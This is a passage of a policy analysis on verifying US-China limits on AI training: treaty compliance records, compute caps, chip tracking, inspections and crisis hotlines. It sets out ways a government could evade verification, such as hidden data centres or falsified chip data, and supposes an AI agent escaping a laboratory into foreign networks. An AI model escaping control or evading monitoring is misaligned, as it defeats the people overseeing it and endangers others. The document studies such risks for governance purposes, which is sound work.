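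In 2019 another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. It combined computer models of the weather with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind often carries air from the Chinese mainland. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Beijing cracked down on illegal producers and users, and by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

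China corrected a serious breach within about a year of its exposure, and the scientists did not need Beijing's permission to find it. The offenders appear to have been companies breaking Chinese law, and a breach of an AI limit might begin the same way. But Beijing gave up very little by enforcing the ban, because cheap foam has no strategic value. The case is good evidence that China can police its factories, but only weak evidence that it would give up something it considered vital.

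China has also used talks as leverage. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round, in November 2023. China broke no promise, because it had not agreed to limit its arsenal, but an AI agreement that relied on regular meetings to settle disputes could stall in the same way. In November 2026, by contrast, Xi met Trump as planned three days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

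### America's record as Beijing can cite it

A Chinese official asked to trust an American promise could point to three agreements that the United States left.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. It allowed either side to leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries other than Russia, and he did not base the decision on any Russian breach.

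Under the 2015 nuclear deal, to which China was also a party, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. By then Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, whereas the United States could restore its sanctions with a signature. Iran began to exceed the limits a year after Trump abandoned the deal.

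The INF Treaty is the case where the United States had the best excuse for leaving, because Russia had broken the treaty. But Trump also cited China's missiles, which the treaty had never covered. The day after the United States left, its new defence secretary said he wanted to put missiles of the type the treaty had banned in Asia. Chinese leaders could easily think the United States was using Russia's cheating as a pretext for threatening China.

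None of these departures was secret. A state that gives notice gains much less than one that cheats in secret, because its rival can start racing on the same day. The six months' notice that the ABM and INF treaties required is short compared with the time needed to develop a missile, but it is about as long as the whole American lead in AI, so a similar clause in an AI agreement would give the side receiving notice relatively more protection. An agreement can survive the risk of lawful withdrawal if each side can restart development within the notice period.

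Lawful withdrawal can also hurt the side that complied. Iran kept to the nuclear deal but lost the benefits when the United States withdrew, and Iran's concessions were harder to reverse than the ones it got in return. If Washington offered China access to chips in return for dismantling an AI project, Beijing would have good reason to fear the same outcome. Both sides would be safer giving up things they could take back at about the same speed.

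An American president can do little to bind the next one. The Iran deal was a political commitment, never submitted to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could drop it at will. Any "joint guardrails" he agrees with Xi may well have the same status. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, yet Bush withdrew without asking the Senate, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. China has also benefited from the president's power to withdraw alone. Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority as part of establishing relations with Beijing, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him in 1979.

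Congress can make it harder for a president to leave an agreement. A law passed in 2023 bars a president from taking the United States out of NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it. Congress could protect an AI agreement the same way, or write the limit into domestic law, which a president couldn't repeal alone but could enforce weakly.

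A one-party state changes leaders less often, but the people under its leader may not keep the promises he makes. Leitenberg found that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about the biological weapons programme, and that Yeltsin seems to have assumed he could abolish it by decree. Even if Xi made a sincere promise, an American president would still need to know whether China's army and companies were keeping it.

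### Why a good record proves little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but deny that this is reassuring. Their view bears on AI because a supporter of an agreement might argue that governments keep most of their treaties and that the famous breaches are exceptions. Downs and his colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states rarely punish one another for breaking treaties and concluded that punishment hardly matters.

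A high rate of compliance with treaties may only mean that governments chose easy ones, since they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect someone to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

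Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the extent to which it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. Many well-kept agreements are shallow by this measure. In 1972, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Even the early Montreal Protocol mostly required cuts that producers were already willing to make.

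Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut them by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. A larger cut requires longer retaliation, and beyond about 37% even permanent retaliation is not enough. These figures are specific to the model, but AI limits have a similar ceiling. If a limit is too ambitious, the threat to resume racing will not prevent cheating.

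Some historical evidence supports the argument made by Downs and colleagues. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, also had the most trouble with compliance. Japan cheated systematically and often in secret, Italy built an oversized cruiser, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. Cheating on CFC-11, which came to light long after Downs and colleagues wrote, also supports their argument. It became a problem once the Montreal Protocol required Chinese factories to give up a chemical they still wanted to use.

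The INF Treaty is harder for them to explain, because it was deep and had no strong penalties. They suggest that it and the arms treaties that followed may be shallower than they look, since the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. That explanation fits the later treaties better, because Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell and four before the Soviet Union broke up.

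By this standard, the existing agreements between Washington and Beijing on AI are easy to keep, so even years of compliance would be very weak evidence that the two governments would keep a limit on training. The Biological Weapons Convention failed, but it had no inspectors, so its failure also cannot show that a well-inspected ban would have failed.

### Secret breaches and open exits

| Agreement | Who broke or left it | How long it stayed hidden | What followed |
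|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban | Soviet Union, secretly | More than 14 years | Denials, then partial access |
| INF Treaty | Russia, secretly | About 3 years before the first suspicions, about 9 before a public accusation | The United States withdrew |
| Test moratorium | Soviet Union, openly | Not hidden, apart from the preparations | American tests within about two weeks |
| Cyber pledge | China, according to American officials | Disputed | Accusations and indictments |
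| CFC-11 ban | Companies in eastern China, secretly | About 5 years | Emissions fell by 2019 |
| ABM Treaty | United States, openly | Not hidden | Russia dropped another arms treaty, START II |
| Iran nuclear deal | United States, openly | Not hidden | Iran exceeded its limits a year later |

In these cases, the secret breaches lasted for years and happened where inspectors had no access or had left. If cheating on an AI limit has to be exposed within months, as the earlier example assumes, none of these detection records is good enough. Exposure led to a quick correction only for CFC-11, where Beijing had little reason to protect the offenders. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when the technologies have so little in common. Some treaties that look successful may also have been broken by someone who was never caught.

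The test moratorium most resembles the pacing that American companies and researchers proposed in 2026. It restricted a step in developing weapons but not existing arsenals. Laboratories continued their research, as AI companies would under a cap on large training runs, and either side could prepare to resume testing without breaking the pause. The moratorium began with parallel announcements and lasted almost three years, even though the governments deeply distrusted each other.

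AI differs from nuclear testing in ways that mostly make it harder to limit. Other countries could detect a Soviet test in the atmosphere, but a training run is more like the small underground explosions that negotiators could not agree how to check. In 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union also had enough nuclear weapons to keep their deterrents even if the other side carried out a surprise series of tests. Nobody can be sure that this would be true of a secret jump in AI. An AI company that pauses training also faces pressure from investors, competitors and customers, whereas the weapons laboratories had no commercial reason to keep testing.

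## Whether limits on AI could be checked

A large AI training run needs thousands of scarce chips, as much electricity as a town and months of time, although seismometers cannot detect it as they can a nuclear test. Most proposals for limiting AI therefore limit computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains that the alternatives are harder to check. Electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for all of it, and data and algorithms take up very little physical space.

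Suppose a government wants to train a model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

1. Together, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁹ gives 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.
3. With 10,000 chips the run takes ten times as long, about four years.

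So a government that wants to break a cap at this level needs either a very large number of chips or a lot of time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts.

A lower cap is much harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². The limits are low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. The 100,000 chips in the example could break the 10²⁴ cap in about seven hours, and 1,000 chips could in 29 days. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.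 At the same speed per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the cap.

Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. For now, inspectors could check a cap that high by concentrating on the world's largest data centres. They would have to account for almost every AI chip in the world to check MIRI's.

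### Finding the chips

Cooling equipment can reveal a large data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s uses rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records can help if the utility cooperates, because a data centre draws steady power day and night, but smelters and paper mills do too.

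For now, satellite detection works fairly well for checking a high cap, because any single site small enough to escape it would need more than four years for the example run. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, which makes the size of each site less informative. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from one study using public images and assumes nobody is trying to hide. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public researchers can.

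Production records narrow the search for advanced AI chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could use these bottlenecks to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. However, TSMC's records would not cover the chips that China makes for itself, so Beijing would have to open its own factories to inspection too.

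The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the example. Most of these may be doing ordinary work for smaller companies, but nobody can currently prove it.

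An agreement could require owners to declare their chips, but Scher and colleagues think each government would assume that the other had left some undeclared. They propose adding challenge inspections, reports from whistleblowers, and searches by police and intelligence agencies.

Export controls could provide some of the groundwork for checking limits on AI. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that could be in place in about a year and would show whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether the buyers are legitimate and whether anyone is using the chips for a forbidden purpose. They think the same checks could help monitor a later international agreement. But on their own, the checks would give Washington information about chips abroad without giving Beijing any about chips in the United States, so China would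 have little reason to see them as a shared system.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

- The owner's declared work is what the chips actually did.
- That work complies with the rules.
- Known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
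- There are no large undeclared data centres.

A cheater will look for the claim that inspectors are worst at checking, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if secret ones are easy to run. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They say each layer could eventually cover all four claims, and they treat satellite images and most other methods as supplements.

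| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Partly in use, with stronger checks about a year away |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | In use |
| Declarations and inspections | Whether chips are where their owner claims, and whether they are switched on | Undeclared sites | Usable once both sides agree |
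| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip processed | Chips whose security someone has broken | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that does not match the owner's declaration | Small violations | Designs and early tests |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few, loyal staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |
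| National intelligence | Any of the above | Well-guarded projects | In use, with uncertain results |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether the inspected country has to grant access. By that test, only satellites and intelligence agencies are fully available to a government whose rival refuses to cooperate.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an influential early proposal for checking training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run produced that snapshot, and governments would watch the chip supply so that nobody could collect many untracked chips.

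Inspectors could detect a large violation by examining a small random sample of a country's declared chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips, a forbidden run uses 1% of them, and examining any one of those would expose the run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, their chance of missing the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Sampling would not detect a run that used only undeclared chips.

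The weak point is the security of the chips. A government that wanted to cheat would hold the chips in its own buildings and could spend months trying to make them produce false data. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Flaws built into a chip are usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

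For this reason, Baker and colleagues also consider separate devices that both sides could take apart and examine. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and a power sensor shows how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training on secure computers and check whether the results matched. If the declared work was real but accounted for only 70% of the computing the chips could have done with the electricity they used, the owner would have to explain the other 30%, though a gap of 2% might be measurement error.

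Research on checking AI limits has reached the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), published in November, uses electrical measurements taken from an Nvidia H200 chip while it ran training, answered queries and did work unrelated to AI. Some of the training was disguised as ordinary service to users. But an inspector would face tens of thousands of chips and an owner with a government's resources. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would help two countries that suspect each other's chips, but it would not find hidden clusters.

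Whistleblowers may reveal violations that monitoring devices miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up quickly. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for a long time, which is a reason for caution. AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a project by doing more of the engineering.

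The technical methods will take longer. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues thought checks inside data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. More than a year later, most of the necessary devices are still designs or early prototypes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart argue that countries can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, for example by letting inspectors into data centres.

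In the extreme case, the owner switches the chips off and inspectors make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as reliable even when other checks fail. A complete halt at a known site is therefore easier to verify than a ceiling on what the site may train, and governments could do it with existing technology. But a halt would shut down every AI service that depended on those chips, which few governments would accept for long.

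### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap on computing could stop working even if inspectors enforced it perfectly, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an equally capable model has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the example would change as follows.

| Years after the cap begins | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in 145 days | Time needed with 10,000 chips |
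|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 4 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 16 months |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 5 months |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 8 weeks |

After about two years, a site at the limit of what satellites reliably detect could train the forbidden model in a few months. Better chips would make this possible sooner, because the same computing power fits into a smaller building. A company could also make progress while obeying the cap. By the third year, a permitted run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing when the cap began.

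Governments could lower the cap by two-thirds every year, but each reduction would mean inspecting more data centres. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress is also uneven, and a single invention could suddenly weaken a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

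They therefore propose restricting research as well. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores such checks and acknowledges that publishing them could help evaders. The research restrictions are the least convincing part of the draft treaty, because a new algorithm can begin as an idea shared by three people and the ban would need the support of scientists who normally publish their work.

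Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can hold for ever. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. By that standard, a cap that worked for three years could be a success, but it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last for decades.

A cap on training also does little about models that already exist. Anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model, which fits on ordinary storage devices, can skip the training. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous or can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which requires more intrusive checks. If AI is already helping to build its successors, as Amodei believes, a limit aimed at recursive self-improvement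 would have to cover the computing that AI systems use to do research, which may look much like ordinary use by customers.

A cap's effect therefore depends on which stages of training it counts. By the estimate Qian cited, a cap that counted only the early stage would leave out most of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit for later training.

### Whether the two governments would admit inspectors

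Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said publicly whether it would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to agree at most on reporting incidents, not on comprehensive rules for AI. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist.

Neither government has required its own country's AI laboratories to allow the kind of access that it would have to grant a rival. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. But no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model. American law doesn't grant that right either,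 although Anthropic has volunteered to admit outside evaluators.

It is also unclear who would carry out inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no institution in either country with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. A US executive order in June 2026 began setting up classified testing for cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies want to lead it. In China, at least eight ministries and other bodies have a stake.

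Both countries have accepted foreign inspectors before. The United States let Soviet inspectors live outside a missile plant in Utah, and China admits the International Atomic Energy Agency to some of its civilian nuclear facilities. Beijing might even find outside checks useful, because local officials could hide violations by an AI company they see as a local champion. During a campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams.

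Data centres hold much more valuable secrets than smokestacks, and the fear of exposing secrets has defeated many arms control proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that, ideally, a country could prove it is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay secure. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to attempt this.

One method uses Confidential Computing, a feature some AI chips already have. Both sides agree on a test program and read its code in advance. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, the chip runs the test without revealing the model to anyone, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from the agreed program. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. A test between rivals would be harder, because a hostile government would have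 the motive and the means to attack the chip.

The other way is to build a small data centre that both countries guard. The inspecting country supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the results, while the host controls the building and everything that leaves it to protect its secrets. The computers rerun parts of the declared training and release little more than a pass or a fail. Nobody has shown that such a site would satisfy both American and Chinese security services, and each would probably suspect the other of hiding something in the equipment or the walls. But a trial with an unimportant model would risk very little, and both governments would learn from it which objections were real.

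### How quickly inspectors could find a violation

How quickly inspectors could detect a violation depends on where it happens and how much access they have. Inspectors stationed at declared data centres with working sensors could probably notice a large forbidden run within days or weeks. Monthly random checks would usually find it in a month or two, well before the end of the 145-day run in the example. The draft treaty needs inspectors with continuous access because, under MIRI's much lower cap, a large data centre could complete a forbidden run in less than a day, and monthly checks could only discover it afterwards.

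Without access, each government would know where most of its rival's large sites were but would have to guess what they were being used for. It might learn of a forbidden model only when somebody used it or talked about it. For the example run, the delay would be at least five months, and perhaps much longer if the developer kept the model for internal research.

There is no dependable upper limit on the size of a secret data centre. Satellites might spot a very large one during construction, but one built from existing, untracked chips could operate until an insider or an intelligence agency exposed it, which often took years in the historical cases. Tracking new chips would gradually reduce this danger as the untracked ones wore out, although better algorithms would let a cheat do more with those that remained.

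It therefore seems possible to detect large violations at declared sites within one to three months, if both governments admit inspectors and spend a few years developing the equipment. The patient government in the earlier example could tolerate a lag of nine months, so it would have about six months left to respond. For the impatient one, which could tolerate three and a half months, detection would come barely soon enough. In late 2026, with no inspectors and no agreed equipment, neither government could count on finding a violation that quickly.

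## Steps that are worth taking without a binding promise

Even if the United States or China concludes that the other will race and sign nothing, it would still benefit from taking some measures. A rival in a hurry is more likely to have an accident, and an AI system that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could attack American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones.

### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI but make its own systems safer, because doing so serves its own security whatever the other does. The two governments would meet to warn each other about new threats and share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

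He thinks the United States has more to teach about technical safety research, and China has more to teach about how to regulate AI in practice, since China has registered and tested models for years without dramatically slowing innovation. He also expects Chinese researchers to develop some future safety methods.

The difficulty is that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that would make a model 25% safer but only 2% more capable.

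Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the race is. In the invented prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing carried a 20% chance of catastrophe. Suppose each side's AI accounts for half of that, and a shared method cuts the rival's half by a quarter, so the total falls to 17.5%. Sharing is then worthwhile as long as the government's chance of leading falls from 50% to no lower than about 48%. If the initial danger were 40%, its chance of leading could fall to about 44%. If there were no danger, it would have no reason to share anything. Two officials can therefore agree about what a method does and still disagree about whether to share it. Nobody can measure safety that finely, so Sheehan suggests keeping to general approaches to testing if technical exchanges look too risky.

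Each government would also learn something about the other's precautions from the exchanges. Sheehan writes that without information, leaders will assume the other side has sacrificed safety for speed. An American official can't take a Chinese official's word that China is testing for a risk, but a detailed conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about it. However, officials who understand a risk may still decide to accept it.

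Parallel safety relies on self-interest, which limits what it can achieve. A country that delays a model for safety's sake bears the whole burden of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it will tend to take the easier precautions and skip some of the harder ones. Parallel safety can plausibly produce better tests and better-guarded laboratories, but it is unlikely to produce a slowdown of many months, and Sheehan accepts that it might be insufficient.

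Treasury Secretary Bessent has taken up part of the idea. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's account of the Shenzhen summit, nine days later, did not describe any agreed safety mechanism.

### How an incident channel would work

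The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have not said how it would work. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that gives rivals a clearer view of each other and makes accidental escalation less likely. The channel would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power.

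Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, offer a provisional design for such a channel. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. In one option, the US State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier companies. The Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military channels.

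A warning might go as follows:

1. An American company discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped and reached computers in China, and it tells the US government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident passes the agreed threshold.
3. They send Beijing a written notice in a standard form, describing what the agent did, which networks it reached and whether it is still active.
4. A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the notice without having to reply to it.
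5. Technical staff on both sides exchange whatever they need to stop the agent.

The first step needs a domestic duty to report, which is underdeveloped in both countries. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, described in IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), would pair a hotline with enforceable federal safety standards, and she also wants developers to report serious failures. Karson and Koh would start on the channel now because they think domestic reporting could take too long to mature.

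Specialists differ about what should trigger a notice. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expected a focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system knocking a hospital offline by mistake. A June 2024 proposal in Lawfare included an American military drone malfunctioning in the South China Sea and a third country's AI starting to accumulate resources on stock markets. Melanie Sisson's list of possible incidents includes deliberate attacks using AI. Karson and Koh would include misuse by criminals or terrorists but leave out attacks attributed to a state, so that the channel isn't used for accusations.

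The hardest case is when a government finds a foreign AI agent inside its power grid and does not yet know whether this is an accident or an attack. Under the proposal that the two governments discussed before the September summit, each could tell the other about an autonomous act that might be mistaken for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. But a government that had launched a real attack could use the same channel to call it an accident. A notice would still give the recipient a claim to check against its own records, and perhaps a reason to wait a few hours before retaliating.

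### Why earlier hotlines went unanswered

China has had crisis lines to Washington since 1998 but has rarely used them in a crisis. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) recounts several examples. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador, though Karson and Koh say calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

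Freeman and McFarland give several reasons why China is reluctant to use a crisis hotline with the United States. Chinese leaders think a hotline encourages the United States to take risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call could spoil. Officials below the top leadership also don't want to speak to foreigners until their leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days.

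The defence hotline did work in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. Beijing feared an American attack and wanted to hear that none was coming. It may also answer a call about a runaway AI if it fears the AI and sees nothing to gain from the emergency.

Fear would not remove the delay at the top, however, and a call on the existing defence line needs 48 hours' notice. Freeman and McFarland therefore favour a text line, an idea they take from the risk analyst Christian Ruhl, on which a junior official could confirm receipt without committing anyone to anything. Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise call for "a habit of talking". If Beijing left routine messages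 unanswered for months, Washington would have lost very little and would know not to count on the line in an emergency.

### How far a lead can be spent

A country in front can also slow down alone for a while. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and drops to half pace. Each month it makes half a month's normal progress, so a rival at full pace gains half a month on it and draws level after 12 months. In general,

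months until parity = lead / (rival's pace − leader's pace).

By then the leader has made only six months' progress in 12 months, so its safety researchers have had six extra months to prepare for the models it has reached. The result depends considerably on the rival's pace.

| Rival's pace while the leader runs at half pace | Months until parity | Extra months for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 125% (it speeds up) | 8 | 4 |
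| 100% | 12 | 6 |
| 75% (it slows because it learns from the leader) | 24 | 12 |
| 50% | Never | No fixed limit |

If a leader is six months ahead and its rival keeps to full pace, the leader can gain six extra months before the rival catches up, however it slows down. For example, it could work at half pace for 12 months or stop for six. If half of the rival's progress depends on the leader's, the extra time doubles to 12 months, whether the leader slows or stops. Chinese models seem to trail American ones by four to nine months, so the United States would have four to nine extra months if China kept to full pace, and eight to 18 if half of China's progress depended on American progress.

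The assumption that China would continue at full pace is doubtful because its companies make part of their progress by following American ones. But they might speed up if they saw a chance to overtake. Beijing could, for example, pool the chips now spread among competing companies, which would make the outcome in the top row of the table more likely.

The assumption that the follower would slow to three-quarters pace is no safer. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's work to learn from, so it may not slow down until it gets close. If it kept to full pace until the gap had halved, then slowed to three-quarters, it would catch up after 18 months instead of 24. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, and the American agencies that call copying the core of China's strategy have an interest in making that claim.

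Both calculations also count every month of progress equally. If AI is speeding up its own development, the last month before parity could matter far more than the first. But even if China caught up, the United States would still have many more chips and could probably pull ahead again at full pace, unless China had already reached the point where AI takes over the research.

### Telling fear from preference

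How long a government can safely slow down depends partly on why its rival is racing. A rival racing out of fear might slow down too, but one that wants to win would use the time to get ahead. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can tell the two apart through costly signals, which are steps a state would take if it were willing to cooperate but not if it hoped to exploit the other.

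A large sacrifice doesn't by itself show that a government intends to hold back, as the earlier invented payoffs illustrate. The frightened government in the assurance game gets 24 from mutual racing and 55 from mutual restraint, so it would sacrifice up to 31 to bring about mutual restraint. The government in deadlock gets 60 from mutual racing and 100 if it races while its rival holds back, so it would sacrifice up to 40 to trick its rival into holding back, which is more than the honest government would sacrifice for mutual restraint.

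A good signal therefore has to hurt a government that wants to win the race more than one that is frightened of AI. Slowing its own frontier projects would do this, because a frightened government believes it is getting safety in return for the lost time, while a government that sees no danger counts only the loss. If the slowdown set the frightened government back by 10 and the other by 45, only the frightened one would accept it. Fast detection also helps. If the rival would discover the deception a quarter of the way into the contest, a government that was only pretending to be frightened would gain just 10 or so. It would then refuse a step that set it back by 12, and the refusal would expose it.

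Even without a binding promise, one side can take smaller steps of the kind the psychologist Charles Osgood recommended in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). It announces a modest concession in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to reciprocate, without making the step conditional on a response. It continues for a while even if the rival does nothing, and always keeps its ability to retaliate. It takes a larger step if the rival reciprocates. If the rival takes advantage, it responds in proportion and leaves the offer open.

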